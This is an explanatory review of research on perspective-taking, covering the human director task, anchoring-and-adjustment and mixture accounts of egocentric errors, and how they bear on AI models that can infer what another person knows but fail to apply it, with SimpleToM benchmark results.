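# When AI models can infer another's perspective but do not use it

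## Perspective-taking, the director task and the difference between ability and use

Perspective-taking is working out what another person can see, knows or means. AI models can often do this when asked directly, but then act or speak as if the other person shared all their information. Suppose a model controls a robot arm at a table with three blocks on it. A person sits opposite, and a small screen hides the largest block from her. A bystander asks the model whether she can see that block, and it correctly answers that she cannot. Then she says "pass me the largest". She can only mean the larger of the two blocks she can see, but the model does not use its earlier answer and hands her the hidden block.

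Psychologists have studied the same lapse in people for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. They divide visual perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 concerns what someone can or cannot see, such as the block behind the screen. Level 2 concerns how a thing looks to them. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, give the example of a numeral lying on a table between two people, which one reads as a 6 and the other as a 9. Children master Level 1 first. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task is influenced by the need to...*, point out that Level 1 may not require any thought about minds, because tracing a line of sight from the person to the object can be enough. Theory of mind is the wider capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions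 to others and to reason with those attributions.

Privileged information is information that one party has and the other lacks, such as the existence of the third block. Common ground is information that both parties have and know they share. An egocentric error is a choice or statement that fits one's own information when the task called for using the other person's. "Egocentric" here does not imply selfishness or complete disregard for the other person. A listener can favour shared objects and still sometimes choose a private one.

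In these experiments, a person's own view is what they can see from their seat. A model's own view is everything in its input: the developer's instructions, the documents and images, the conversation so far, and the output of any tools. If that input describes the whole table, the model's view includes the hidden block as fully as the other two. The other person's narrower view isn't given separately, so the model has to infer it from the full input. The model makes an egocentric error when it answers from the full input instead.

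### Ability, use and the gap between them

Ability, or competence, is what a model can do when conditions favour it, for example when someone asks it directly. Use is whether the model applies that ability unprompted in the task at hand. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) adopts the psychologist Ian Apperly's division of the path from ability to use into stages. A person calculates what someone else sees or believes, stores the result, and uses it to interpret or predict what the other person does. The robot arm in the example completed the first stage, as its answer to the bystander shows, but failed somewhere after it.

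To measure this, researchers put two kinds of question to a model about the same scenes. An explicit question asks outright what someone sees, knows or believes. An applied question needs the same inference and does not mention it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, define the explicit-to-applied gap as a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

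Suppose a test has 40 scenes, each with one explicit and one applied question, and every question has two answer options. A model that gets 38 explicit questions right (95%) and 18 applied ones (45%) has a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that gets 38 of each kind right has a gap of zero, but so does a model that gets 20 of each kind right, which is no better than chance. A small gap therefore doesn't show how well a model performs unless the two accuracies are also given, which is why Saxena and colleagues report all three numbers. The gap can also be negative, when a model does better on the applied questions.

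Combining the two kinds of question into one score hides the problem. On one set of short stories, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Its overall score was 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The prediction score is far enough below 50% to show that the model was systematically biased towards the wrong answer on those questions.

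A large gap still does not prove that a model has an ability it fails to use. To answer applied questions about what someone will do, a model needs common sense about causes and habits as well as an understanding of the person's mental state, and it may lack some of that common sense. Saxena and colleagues distinguish between the hypothesis that the model lacks some of the reasoning that leads from a recognised belief to a predicted action and the hypothesis that it has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently. The gap would be the same size in either case, so telling them apart takes further experiments that vary the help a model gets.

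### The director task in people

Human adults also sometimes fail to use another person's perspective even when they can infer it, and researchers usually test for this with the director task. The task is based on a 1970s game in which two people on either side of a screen had to arrange drawings by talking to each other. Adults found that game trivially easy. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues changed it so that the two players could see different things.

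*Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) describes a version of the task in which a participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of an upright four-by-four grid of slots holding everyday objects. The director was a research assistant following a script, but participants believed the roles had been assigned at random. He held a photograph of the objects in a different arrangement and told the participant, move by move, how to match it. Covers on some slots blocked his view of their contents. The participant could see everything and had good reason to know what the director could not see, because the two had swapped roles for a practice round and the photograph showed the same slots blocked.

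Each round included a critical instruction. In one grid, which held three candles of different sizes with the smallest in a covered slot, the director asked for "the small candle". He could see only the two larger candles, so he meant the smaller of those, which was the middle-sized candle to the participant. In control rounds, a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle, so the instruction could refer to only one candle.

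When the grid contained a hidden candle, or its equivalent in other rounds, the 20 participants reached for the hidden object 23% of the time. In 6% of rounds they stopped themselves, and in 17% they picked the object up and moved it. Nobody reached for the monkey or its counterparts. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the hidden object on average 584 milliseconds before they first looked at the shared one, and that they settled on the right object about a second and a half later than in control rounds.

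Some participants may have lost track of which slots were covered, so in a second experiment Keysar and colleagues had 40 new participants put the objects into the covered slots themselves. The error rate hardly changed, at 20%, of which 15% were full grabs. Eye tracking showed that in the five seconds before the critical instruction, participants looked mostly at the shared objects, as though getting ready to choose among them. They had the director's limits in mind but still searched the covered slots once they heard the instruction. The data could not show whether common ground has no effect at that first moment or just too little, and explanations of why people err still differ on this point.

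A follow-up in 2003 by Keysar, Lin and Barr produced higher figures. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and that 71% of them did so at least once in four chances, compared with none in the control condition. To make the director's ignorance obvious, the experimenters had participants seal the hidden object in an opaque bag themselves, and in one condition the director held a false belief about what was in it. Neither measure made participants better at using her perspective.

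Later experimenters moved the task to a computer screen. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010), in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, gave it to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. Before the trials, every participant correctly named one object that the director could not see and one that they could both see. During the trials, however, a large proportion of every age group, adults included, frequently failed to use this information. This is the closest human counterpart to the robot arm, because the same person answers the explicit question correctly but picks the wrong object when given an instruction.

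### The same shelves with a rule instead of a director

Besides taking the director's perspective, participants must keep a restriction in mind and resist choosing the object that best fits the words. Difficulty with either might explain the errors. A control condition replaces the director with a rule to ignore anything in a slot with a grey background. These are the slots the director could not see into, so the correct answers stay the same.

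People do better with the rule. Apperly, Carroll and colleagues (2010), in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, found more errors when adults interpreted instructions from the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule. Having to switch between perspectives, by contrast, made no difference to how often they failed. Dumontheil and colleagues found the same advantage for the rule across their age groups, although all their participants did the director trials first, and practice may have flattered the rule. Legg and colleagues avoided that problem with separate groups of about 30 adults each. The error rate was 16.7% for people who had to judge what the director could see and 3.9% for people with the rule. (Five people in the rule group failed a comprehension check at the end and dropped out of the analysis, and nobody in the other group did, so the true difference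 may be a little smaller.)

Their third group had a harder, Level 2 task. Red translucent panels covered some slots, and participants had to work out which objects looked purple or orange to the director. If people made their errors while calculating the director's view, this group should have done worst. Its error rate was 10.0%, which was not statistically different from the Level 1 group's, so the errors seem to arise after the calculation. Wang and colleagues add that participants have little to store in the standard task, because the covers stay in sight throughout, which leaves the use stage as the most likely source of the errors.

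The age pattern in Dumontheil and colleagues fits this. Performance with the rule stopped improving by the mid-teens, while performance with the director kept improving into adulthood. The direct comparison of older teenagers with adults was only marginally significant, though the difference in pattern between the two conditions was clearer. Correct answers came faster with the director than with the rule, so those who took his view were not slow at it. The researchers speculate that in late adolescence, people's tendency to take another's perspective grows more than their efficiency at it.

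No single percentage describes how egocentric adults are, because the size of the effect depends heavily on the version of the task. Samuel and colleagues asked people to judge the colour of a disc seen through a filter. When participants could not see the filtered disc, knowing its true colour biased their answers. This egocentric bias disappeared when they were told to imagine how the disc looked to another person. *Flexible egocentricity* (Samuel, Roehr-Brackin and colleagues, 2019) used short instructions such as "the top clock" and a practice round that participants had to complete without error. Accuracy in the main conditions was between 93% and 98%, and where only one director gave instructions, taking the ignorant director's view delayed responses by about 90 milliseconds.

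### Theory of mind or selective attention

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, doubts that the task measures theory of mind. A participant who ignores the covered slots will make no errors, even if she never thinks about the director. Another participant may glance at a hidden object because he is keeping track of what the director knows. The usual measures count wrong grabs and stray looks, so they would rank the first participant above the second.

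She built a version to show this. Pairs of students at University College London sat at two computers with four-cell grids. One cell was grey, and the follower understood that the director saw nothing there. Halfway through, the experimenter moved the grey cell on the director's screen without telling anyone. The director might then see two fish and ask for "the orange fish", while on the follower's screen the other fish, a blue one, was in the grey cell. A follower who was modelling the director's knowledge had a reason to wonder why she mentioned the colour if she could see only one fish. Of 21 followers, 16 grew suspicious that the director could sometimes see into the grey cell. Four others reported that they had tried to block that cell from view. By the usual measures those four would be "model perspective-takers", but they did not notice that the director could see into it.

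The experiment shows that good performance is possible without theory of mind, but it is weaker evidence about bad performance. Every click was correct with four cells, so there were no egocentric choices to explain, and the unsuspicious followers made too few eye movements for a reliable analysis. Rubio-Fernández's second criticism does apply to errors. People ordinarily know and talk about things they can't see, but the director task requires participants to suppress the assumption that the director does too and treat the director as ignorant of everything behind a cover.

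The rule control is the first reply to Rubio-Fernández. If the task tested only attention, ignoring grey slots should be as hard as ignoring slots that the director cannot see, but it is usually easier. This reply is not conclusive, because the difference has another possible explanation. Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) replaced the director with a picture of a camera and got similar performance, which they took to mean that participants track positions in space and rarely think about minds. On their account, the rule is easier because it needs no such tracking. Rubio-Fernández interprets the camera result differently. The director in those experiments was a drawing with a recorded voice, so participants could only pretend that it had a mental state, just as they could with a camera.

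In *A new Director task*, Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger give two possible explanations for why people suffer interference from their own view. They may fail to adopt the director's view, or they may lack the control to inhibit their own. Wang and colleagues tested both possibilities by varying the instructions. All participants heard that the director could not see certain objects and could not ask for them. Some also heard a worked example, which explained that if the director asks for the short torch, they may be tempted by one she cannot see, but she must mean the other one. The example cut egocentric errors from 55.8% to 5.5%.

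They then split the example in two and gave each half to a different group of about 25 people.

| What the example spelled out | Egocentric errors |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 37.7% |
| Only that the tempting object is not available to the director | 21.0% |
| Only which object the director must mean | 13.0% |
| Both halves | 9.1% |

Only the half of the example about what the director must mean had a statistically significant effect. If the attention account were right, the warning against the tempting object should have helped at least as much. Participants who got the warning did make fewer errors, and scores within the groups varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate effect, but a Bayesian comparison favoured no effect by about 28 to 1. Participants seem to have skipped the step from "she cannot see it" to "so she means the other one". They were able to take that step,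 since a sentence or two was enough to get most of them to do so. They had not merely misunderstood the task either, because even with the full example, people who had answered correctly once still made errors afterwards.

Hawkins and Goodman raise a different problem, the director's wording. In the script, the director asks for "the tape", meaning a cassette, while a roll of sticky tape that fits the word better is hidden from her. A real speaker who knows that she can't see some of the objects would try to be precise, and a listener who expects this will reasonably pick the object that fits best. Hawkins and Goodman ran the task online with pairs of ordinary participants. When directors had to send the original scripted lines, their partners tried to move the hidden object in 43% of cases. When directors could phrase the requests themselves, they chose more precise words and the figure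 fell to 24%, or 10% without the two most confusable pairs of objects. So the script accounts for a good part of the classic error rate, but some errors remain even when speakers are cooperative.

None of these experiments reads the mechanism off accuracy alone, and Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues, in *A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference*, argue that nobody can. They describe a listener as a mixture of two:

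P(object | words) = (1 − ρ) × P_attention(object | words) + ρ × P_mind(object | words)

The first listener considers only the mutually visible objects and takes the words literally. The second reasons about what a cooperative speaker would have said to infer both which object she means and which cell she cannot see. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, is a person's propensity to reason like the second listener. On ordinary trials both listeners choose the same object, so the choices don't reveal ρ. The proposed test reuses the orange fish, because people who reason like the second listener should respond to it more slowly and report suspicion afterwards.

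For AI models, the dispute over whether the director task tests attention or mind-reading affects the interpretation of successes more than failures. A model that passes may only have ruled out every object that its input marks as hidden, so passing is weak evidence of theory of mind. A failure is more informative when the model has just correctly answered the explicit question about what the director can see. The model then had the relevant fact and did not apply it, whether the missing step was attention or mind-reading, as long as the instruction could not sensibly be read as referring to the hidden object.

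### Three pressures on use

Three conditions are likely to affect whether a model uses an inference it can make. One is that nobody mentions what the other person can see, so the model has to take this into account without being prompted. In a study by Dumontheil and colleagues, participants answered direct questions perfectly but made mistakes once the questions stopped.

The second is a long context. The fact that someone left the room, or never received a message, may appear thousands of words before it becomes relevant. Storing that fact then becomes a separate problem, as it does for children. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 8- and 10-year-olds made more egocentric errors when they had to remember whose perspective an object belonged to.

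The third is little room to reason. For people, this means time pressure. Wang and colleagues gave participants four seconds from the first informative word, and Keysar and colleagues suggest that listeners fall back on their own view because conversation demands quick responses and the shortcut usually works. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. Time pressure for a model can therefore only mean fewer tokens before the answer, whether through a low reasoning-effort setting, a cap on the length of the reasoning trace, or a demand for the answer alone. A prompt that says "answer quickly" adds time pressure only to the extent that it shortens the text before the answer, and a slow server adds none.

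## Anchoring and adjustment as an explanation of egocentric errors

Listeners in the director task sometimes reach for an object even though they know the director cannot see it. The best-known explanation is that people start from their own view of a situation, adjust it towards the other person's, and stop too early. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) tested this idea in five experiments in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. They took it from the "anchoring and adjustment" heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 in research on numerical guesses. For example, most people don't know when George Washington was first elected president, but they know it was after 1776, so they start from that year and move forward until they reach a year that seems plausible.

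### Start, jump and stop

A person who wonders how something seems to someone else first takes her own impression as a provisional answer. If she has no reason to think the other person's impression differs, she stops there. Otherwise she adjusts her answer in jumps away from her own impression, checking after each jump whether the other person could plausibly see it that way. She stops at the first answer that seems plausible, even if a better one lies further on. Because she starts from her own impression, that answer tends to fall at the edge of the plausible range closest to it.

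A formula summarises the result:

estimate = own view + k × (other's view − own view)

When k is 0, she reports her own view, and when k is 1, she gets the other person's view exactly right. In these terms, Epley and colleagues expect k to be below 1 in most cases.

Suppose Maria knows that a colleague's email was a joke, and she estimates how many of 100 readers who don't know this would take it as one. She starts from her own impression, which suggests 90. The true number is 50. She would find anything from 40 to 70 plausible, and she adjusts in steps of 10, so she rejects 90 and 80 and settles on 70. Then k, the fraction of the needed adjustment that she makes, is (70 − 90) / (50 − 90) = 0.5. In a hurry she might accept 80, which makes k 0.25. With a prize at stake she might continue to 60, which makes k 0.75. So k depends on where she stops adjusting and is not a fixed trait of hers.

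The same formula can also be written as a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − k) × own view + k × other's view

Someone who blended the two views in a single step could therefore also arrive at 70. The size of an error can't show that anyone adjusted, so Epley and colleagues had to look at what makes the error grow or shrink, how long people take to answer, and where their answers fall within the range they find plausible.

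### Deadlines, prizes and plausible ranges

In the first experiment, 70 students read short stories about a man called Tom and heard messages he had left on an answering machine. In one message, he tells a friend that you have to see a certain comedian to believe how funny he is. Some students had read that Tom loved the show, making the message sincere, and others that he hated it, making it sarcastic. One group judged what Tom meant, while the other predicted how the friend, who didn't know what Tom thought of the show, would interpret the message.

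On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), the first group's answers differed by 1.13 points between the two versions of the stories, and the second group's differed by 0.61. The recording was the same in both versions, so the friend's reaction could not depend on which version a student had read, and the correct difference was zero. That gives k = (1.13 − 0.61) / 1.13, or about 0.46. The students knew they had to allow for the friend's ignorance, but they made a little less than half the necessary adjustment.

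Adjustment takes time, so a deadline should cut it short. In the second experiment, 96 students predicted whether the listener would hear sarcasm, and half of them had three seconds to answer. These hurried students predicted sarcasm 66% of the time after a story in which things went badly and 28% of the time after one in which things went well. Among students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The hurried students also took longer to predict that the listener would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than that he would agree (820 milliseconds).

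The deadline result is strong evidence that some of the correction takes time. The response times are weaker evidence, because any process that has to reconcile two views would probably be slower when the views differ.

In the third experiment, the researchers stopped 61 students outside a university dining hall, told them which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi, and let them taste both. The students then estimated how many uninformed tasters could tell the drinks apart; in an earlier test, half could. The average estimate was 64.8%, but it fell to 54.4% among students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer. The prize made the students less egocentric, but it may not have made them adjust further, because they could have worked out that guessing between two cups is right half the time.

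A fourth experiment used head movements. Earlier research had found that people accept ideas more readily while nodding than while shaking their heads, so nodders should stop adjusting sooner. The 53 participants listened to a song played backwards, and some of them knew in advance which phrase to listen for. Among those who knew, nodders estimated that 55% of uninformed people would hear the phrase, and head-shakers estimated 44%. Among those who had not known, nodders estimated 16% and head-shakers 28%, a reversal that is expected if they started from a low number and adjusted upwards. This is the least secure of the five results because the overall pattern was only just statistically significant and neither difference was significant separately.

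The fifth experiment tested the stopping rule. Some students estimated what percentage of readers would find an email from Tom sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they considered plausible. Half of each group had to answer within three seconds.

| Background story | Deadline | Average estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things went badly | None | 60.8% | 59.3% to 73.2% |
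| Things went well | None | 78.1% | 64.1% to 78.3% |
| Things went badly | 3 seconds | 44.3% | 58.6% to 73.1% |
| Things went well | 3 seconds | 83.1% | 65.0% to 78.2% |

Without a deadline, the estimates lay almost exactly at the end of the range closest to the student's own reading of the email. Epley and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the idea that people simply give too little weight to the other person's view. They argue that any weighting would shift the ends of the range along with the estimate, so the estimate would stay near the middle.

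The rows with a deadline complicate this argument. The ranges hardly changed, but the estimate after a bad event fell about 14 points below the range the other students had called plausible. Epley and colleagues explain this by saying that a deadline makes people accept less plausible answers while adjusting, and that people who give a range are not adjusting at all. This explanation is compatible with the stopping rule, but it weakens the test, because if the two groups were thinking in different ways, one group's range is a poor guide to what the other would have accepted.

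Epley and colleagues expect people to start from themselves only when their own view seems a sensible starting point. A logger who wonders what environmentalists think may start from a stereotype instead, and people on opposite sides of a dispute tend to exaggerate how much they differ. The account also fits percentage estimates more naturally than choices between objects, because a listener in the director task can't choose something halfway between a hidden candle and a visible one. Epley and colleagues reply that a yes-or-no judgment usually rests on a graded one, such as how likely it is that the other person understands. This is reasonable, but they did not test it on choices between objects.

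### Children, speakers and busy listeners

Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004), in *Perspective taking in children and adults*, recorded the eye movements of adults and children aged 4 to 12 as they responded to ambiguous requests. Both groups were equally likely to look first at the object that only they could see, but the adults were better at then choosing the object that the speaker could also see. This suggests that adults still start from their own perspective but have become better at correcting for it.

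*Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults* (Surtees and Apperly, 2012) found partial support for anchoring and adjustment, using a different visual task with 136 participants. Participants' own view interfered with their judgments of another person's, and this interference was no smaller in adults than in children aged 6 to 10. Participants also found it harder to judge their own view when the other person's differed. They seem to have worked out the other person's view even when they didn't need it, which is difficult to explain if people start from their own view and only then consider someone else's.

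Speakers show a pattern similar to that of listeners. Suppose a speaker is describing a circle and can see a larger one beside it. "The small circle" helps only if the listener can also see the larger one. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had people describe objects with and without a deadline. Speakers without a deadline relied less on comparisons that the listener could not make, while those with a deadline did not distinguish between shared and private information. Horton and Keysar conclude that speakers first plan what to say without considering the listener, then check the plan for anything the listener could not know.

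Mental load has much the same effect as time pressure. *Reflexively mindblind* (Lin, Keysar and Epley, 2010) found that people with less working memory were worse at using what a speaker knew to interpret her instructions. In a second experiment, a distracting task also made people worse at this. People used their own knowledge without effort but needed attention to take the speaker's into account.

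These experiments are good evidence that using another person's view takes effort, but it is less clear from them whether people start from their own view and adjust afterwards. A deadline or a distraction would also increase errors if people considered both views from the start but gave the other person's less weight when they were short of attention. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to look at the first moments after an instruction.

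### Weighing both views at once

Several experiments have found that listeners favour shared objects from the start. In *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) tracked listeners' eyes as they followed a speaker's instructions. A private object interfered when it was identical to the shared one the speaker meant, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared object. In *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) also found that listeners used the difference between shared and private objects from the earliest moments to narrow down what the speaker might mean.

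These results seem to contradict those of the original director task, where people looked at the hidden object first. One likely reason is that the hidden object in that task, such as the smallest candle, matched the words better. In Hanna and colleagues' experiment, the two objects matched the words equally well, so only the speaker's view could favour one over the other.

The account that best accommodates both results is that people weigh the two views together. Hawkins, who also worked on the director's wording, calls this simultaneous integration. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson turned it into a formula in 2016, and Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller (2016), in *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, extended it from listeners to speakers. For a listener it is:

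P(object | words) ∝ α × P(words | object, own view) × P(object | own view) + (1 − α) × P(words | object, shared view) × P(object | shared view)

The weight α is the share the listener gives to her own view. P(words | object, view) is the probability that a speaker would use those words for that object if the scene held only what that view contains. P(object | view) is the probability that the speaker would mention the object at all in that scene. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to sum to 1.

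Suppose a listener sees three candles, the smallest of which is hidden from the speaker, and that within each view every visible candle is equally likely to be the one mentioned. In the listener's own view, "the small candle" can only be the hidden one, which has a prior probability of 1/3. In the shared view, it can only be the middle-sized one, which has a prior probability of 1/2. If the listener gives her own view weight α and the shared view weight 1 − α, the hidden candle scores α/3 and the middle-sized one (1 − α)/2. Normalizing these scores gives the hidden candle a probability of 40% when α is 0.5 and 18% when α is 0.25. The listener makes egocentric errors in both cases, even though she always takes the speaker's view into account.

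Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, estimated these weights from 152 people who took turns as speaker and listener. Speakers used a size word such as "big" 8% of the time when the object was the only one of its kind, and 98% of the time when both people could see a second one of a different size. When only the speaker could see the second object, they used a size word 66% of the time. If speakers mixed the two views, then 0.66 = α × 0.98 + (1 − α) × 0.08, so α is 0.64. For listeners, an α of 0.27 best fitted their eye movements. So the same people relied mostly on their own view when they spoke and mostly on their partner's when they listened, though Ryskin and colleagues caution that they had to estimate the two numbers in different ways.

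Both weights fell during the session, from 0.73 to 0.57 for speakers and from 0.43 to 0.20 for listeners. The speakers' drop is clear, but the listeners' drop depends more on the model because their eye movements alone showed no reliable change over time.

Mozuraitis and colleagues found the same in-between behaviour with knowledge instead of sight, as speakers only partly allowed for what their partner didn't know. They showed 80 speakers objects such as a crayon shaped like a Lego block, then had them ask a partner for an ordinary crayon nearby. When the partner also knew that the "Lego" was a crayon, 92% of requests included an extra description to tell the two crayons apart. When only the speaker knew, 65% did, compared with 26% when an unrelated object replaced the Lego-shaped crayon.

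The weakness of the mixture account is that some value of α will fit almost any error rate between the two extremes. Ryskin and colleagues say it is an open question how people choose their weights. The formula can describe the effect of a deadline as a larger α, but unlike anchoring, it gives no reason to expect that effect.

The two accounts could be combined if α starts high and falls as a person thinks. They would then differ only on whether α starts at 1, which would mean that the other person's view plays no part at first. The early preference for shared objects suggests that α starts below 1, at least when the words fit both objects equally well. Anchoring remains the better explanation of how people estimate what others will think, where the deadline effects are large.

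### Holding back one's own view, or hearing a different request

A study of switching between views also counts against the idea that people always start from their own view. Samuel and colleagues had 40 people follow instructions from two directors, one who saw everything the participant saw and one who did not. When the same director spoke twice in a row, people responded 184 milliseconds faster from their own view. When the speaker had just changed, the advantage shrank to 14 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. Switching back to their own view slowed people by 173 milliseconds, while switching away from it barely slowed them. Bilingual people are likewise slowed more by switching back to their stronger language than by switching away from it.

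Samuel and colleagues infer that people suppress their own view to take another's and then need time to lift that suppression. If every judgment started from one's own view, people should have been quicker to judge from their own view even just after a switch. People might still start from their own view by default, but what they have just done can override that default.

Another rival explanation is that listeners know what the speaker sees and have time to use that knowledge, but interpret her request differently, for instance by choosing whatever best fits her words. Errors in the director task drop when requests are clearer or instructions are fuller, which supports this explanation.

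This account explains the experiments with Tom's messages much less well. Participants already knew what Tom meant and only had to say how someone else would interpret it, yet their errors still reflected their private knowledge. More than one process may well be involved, with wording important when people follow requests and insufficient adjustment important when they estimate what others think.

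### What each account predicts for a model

Applying these accounts to AI models takes some translation, since they weren't devised with models in mind. The anchor would be the answer that fits the model's full input, including privileged information. In the robot-arm example, that is the largest block on the table. Adjustment would be any later move towards the answer that fits what the other person can see. Time would be the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Some adjustment could also happen during the computation of a single token, where it would not show in the text.

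| What the experimenter changes | Anchoring and adjustment | Both views weighed at once | Request read differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model answers at once | The answer that fits the full input | A blend, with the other view already counting | The object that best fits the words |
| More reasoning before the answer | Errors fall gradually, then level off | No change unless reasoning shifts the weights | Little change unless the model reinterprets the request |
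| More to keep track of | Errors rise | Errors rise if the other person's view loses weight | Little change |
| Clearer wording | Little change | Errors fall as the words favour the shared object | Errors drop sharply |

If the anchoring account is right, egocentric errors should fall gradually as a model reasons more, but only up to a point. People stop adjusting when an answer seems good enough, and a model could do the same. Raising the token limit would then make no difference to a model that already stops well short of it. A higher reasoning-effort setting, or an instruction to check the answer, might help if it made the model less likely to accept its first answer.

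Questions with graded answers, such as how many readers will understand a message, can show a model adjusting part of the way, but a choice between two blocks can't. If the model switches abruptly from the wrong block to the right one at a different point in each scene, the average over hundreds of scenes will still look like a gentle curve. To tell gradual adjustment from a sudden switch, researchers need the results for each scene, or the probabilities that the model assigns to each block before it chooses.

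Those probabilities also offer a test of the mixture account. If the model weighs both views from the start, it should give the shared block a good share of the probability even when it answers without reasoning, and making the private block fit the words better should reduce that share. If the model anchors instead, it should at first give most of the probability to the private block, even when both blocks fit the words equally well.

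Reasoning traces may also provide evidence of adjustment. In an earlier study that Epley and colleagues cite, people wearing an embarrassing T-shirt guessed how many others in the room would recognise the face on it. Of the participants, 73% said they had considered another number first, and 72% of those had considered a higher one, as expected if they started from their own view and adjusted away from it. A model that adjusts might likewise mention the hidden block first and then reject it. Its traces should also be longer when the two views differ than when they agree. This would be supporting evidence at best, since a model might write more just because the question is harder, and a trace may omit steps that led to the answer.

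Cognitive load is the hardest condition to translate from people to models. In people, a second task competes with the first for limited attention. A long document may have a similar effect on a model, but it also makes the relevant fact harder to find. If errors rise with length, the model may be failing to retrieve what the other person knows rather than adjusting too little. A fairer comparison would keep that fact close to the question and add other demands, such as more instructions to follow at once.

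Changing the wording of the request gives the clearest contrast. If the person asks for "the larger of the two I can see" and the model hands over the right block without extra reasoning, it can probably work out what she sees easily. But the longer request also mentions her view, so it would help a model that starts from its own perspective and adjusts, too. A better test would change the noun to make the request more precise without mentioning sight.

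### Why stray numbers are a different matter

In research on AI models, "anchoring" usually means that a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it, not that the model starts from its own perspective. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions asked for a comparison first, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then for the model's own figure. Others followed an irrelevant remark, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. By the paper's criteria, the numbers swayed the models on 22% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models were the least affected, at 22% and 25%.

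Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, contrasts two later studies whose results conflict. In a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues, reasoning models were less anchored in price negotiations. In a 2026 study by Lou and Sun, stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number. In Jhang's own experiment, models see the same numbers labelled either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The labels matter because moving towards a reliable source's figure may be a sensible use of evidence, but moving towards a random number is not.

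These experiments provide little evidence about perspective-taking. They involve no second person whose knowledge differs from the model's, and the number comes from outside, whereas an egocentric error starts from the model's own answer, which is often correct. Epley and colleagues make a similar distinction for people. They argue that numbers supplied by an experimenter influence estimates mostly by bringing matching facts to mind, and that rewards for accuracy do little to weaken this effect. Rewards do help when people start from a number of their own that they know to be wrong. A model could therefore ignore irrelevant numbers, such as those from a slot machine, and still hand over the hidden block, or be easily swayed by such numbers and still keep perfect track of what the other person can see.

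## Knowing what a character knows and predicting what the character does

Short stories are a convenient way to measure the explicit-to-applied gap, because researchers can ask both kinds of question about the same few words. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, did this with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

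- Awareness (explicit): is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour (applied): will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgment (applied): Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will pay, which is reasonable. A model that expects her to report the mould, or blames her for paying, makes an egocentric error by treating its own privileged information as if she had it too.

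The stories leave out words such as "sees", "notices" and "believes". Many earlier tests included them, so a model could succeed by matching "does not notice" with "is unaware". Here it has to know that the can is opaque. The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden faults, bags with unexpected contents, locked devices, and cheating in an exam on another floor. Each story is only two sentences long, so a model's mistakes can't be due to losing track of a long text.

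Four language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept a story only if none of three human annotators objected to it. The annotators checked that the character was unlikely to notice the problem, and that each of the two possible actions fitted either a character who knew about the problem or one who didn't, but not both. For example, Mary would report the mould only if she knew about it.

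Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, which answered each question with a letter. Eight of them show the range of results:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
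| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

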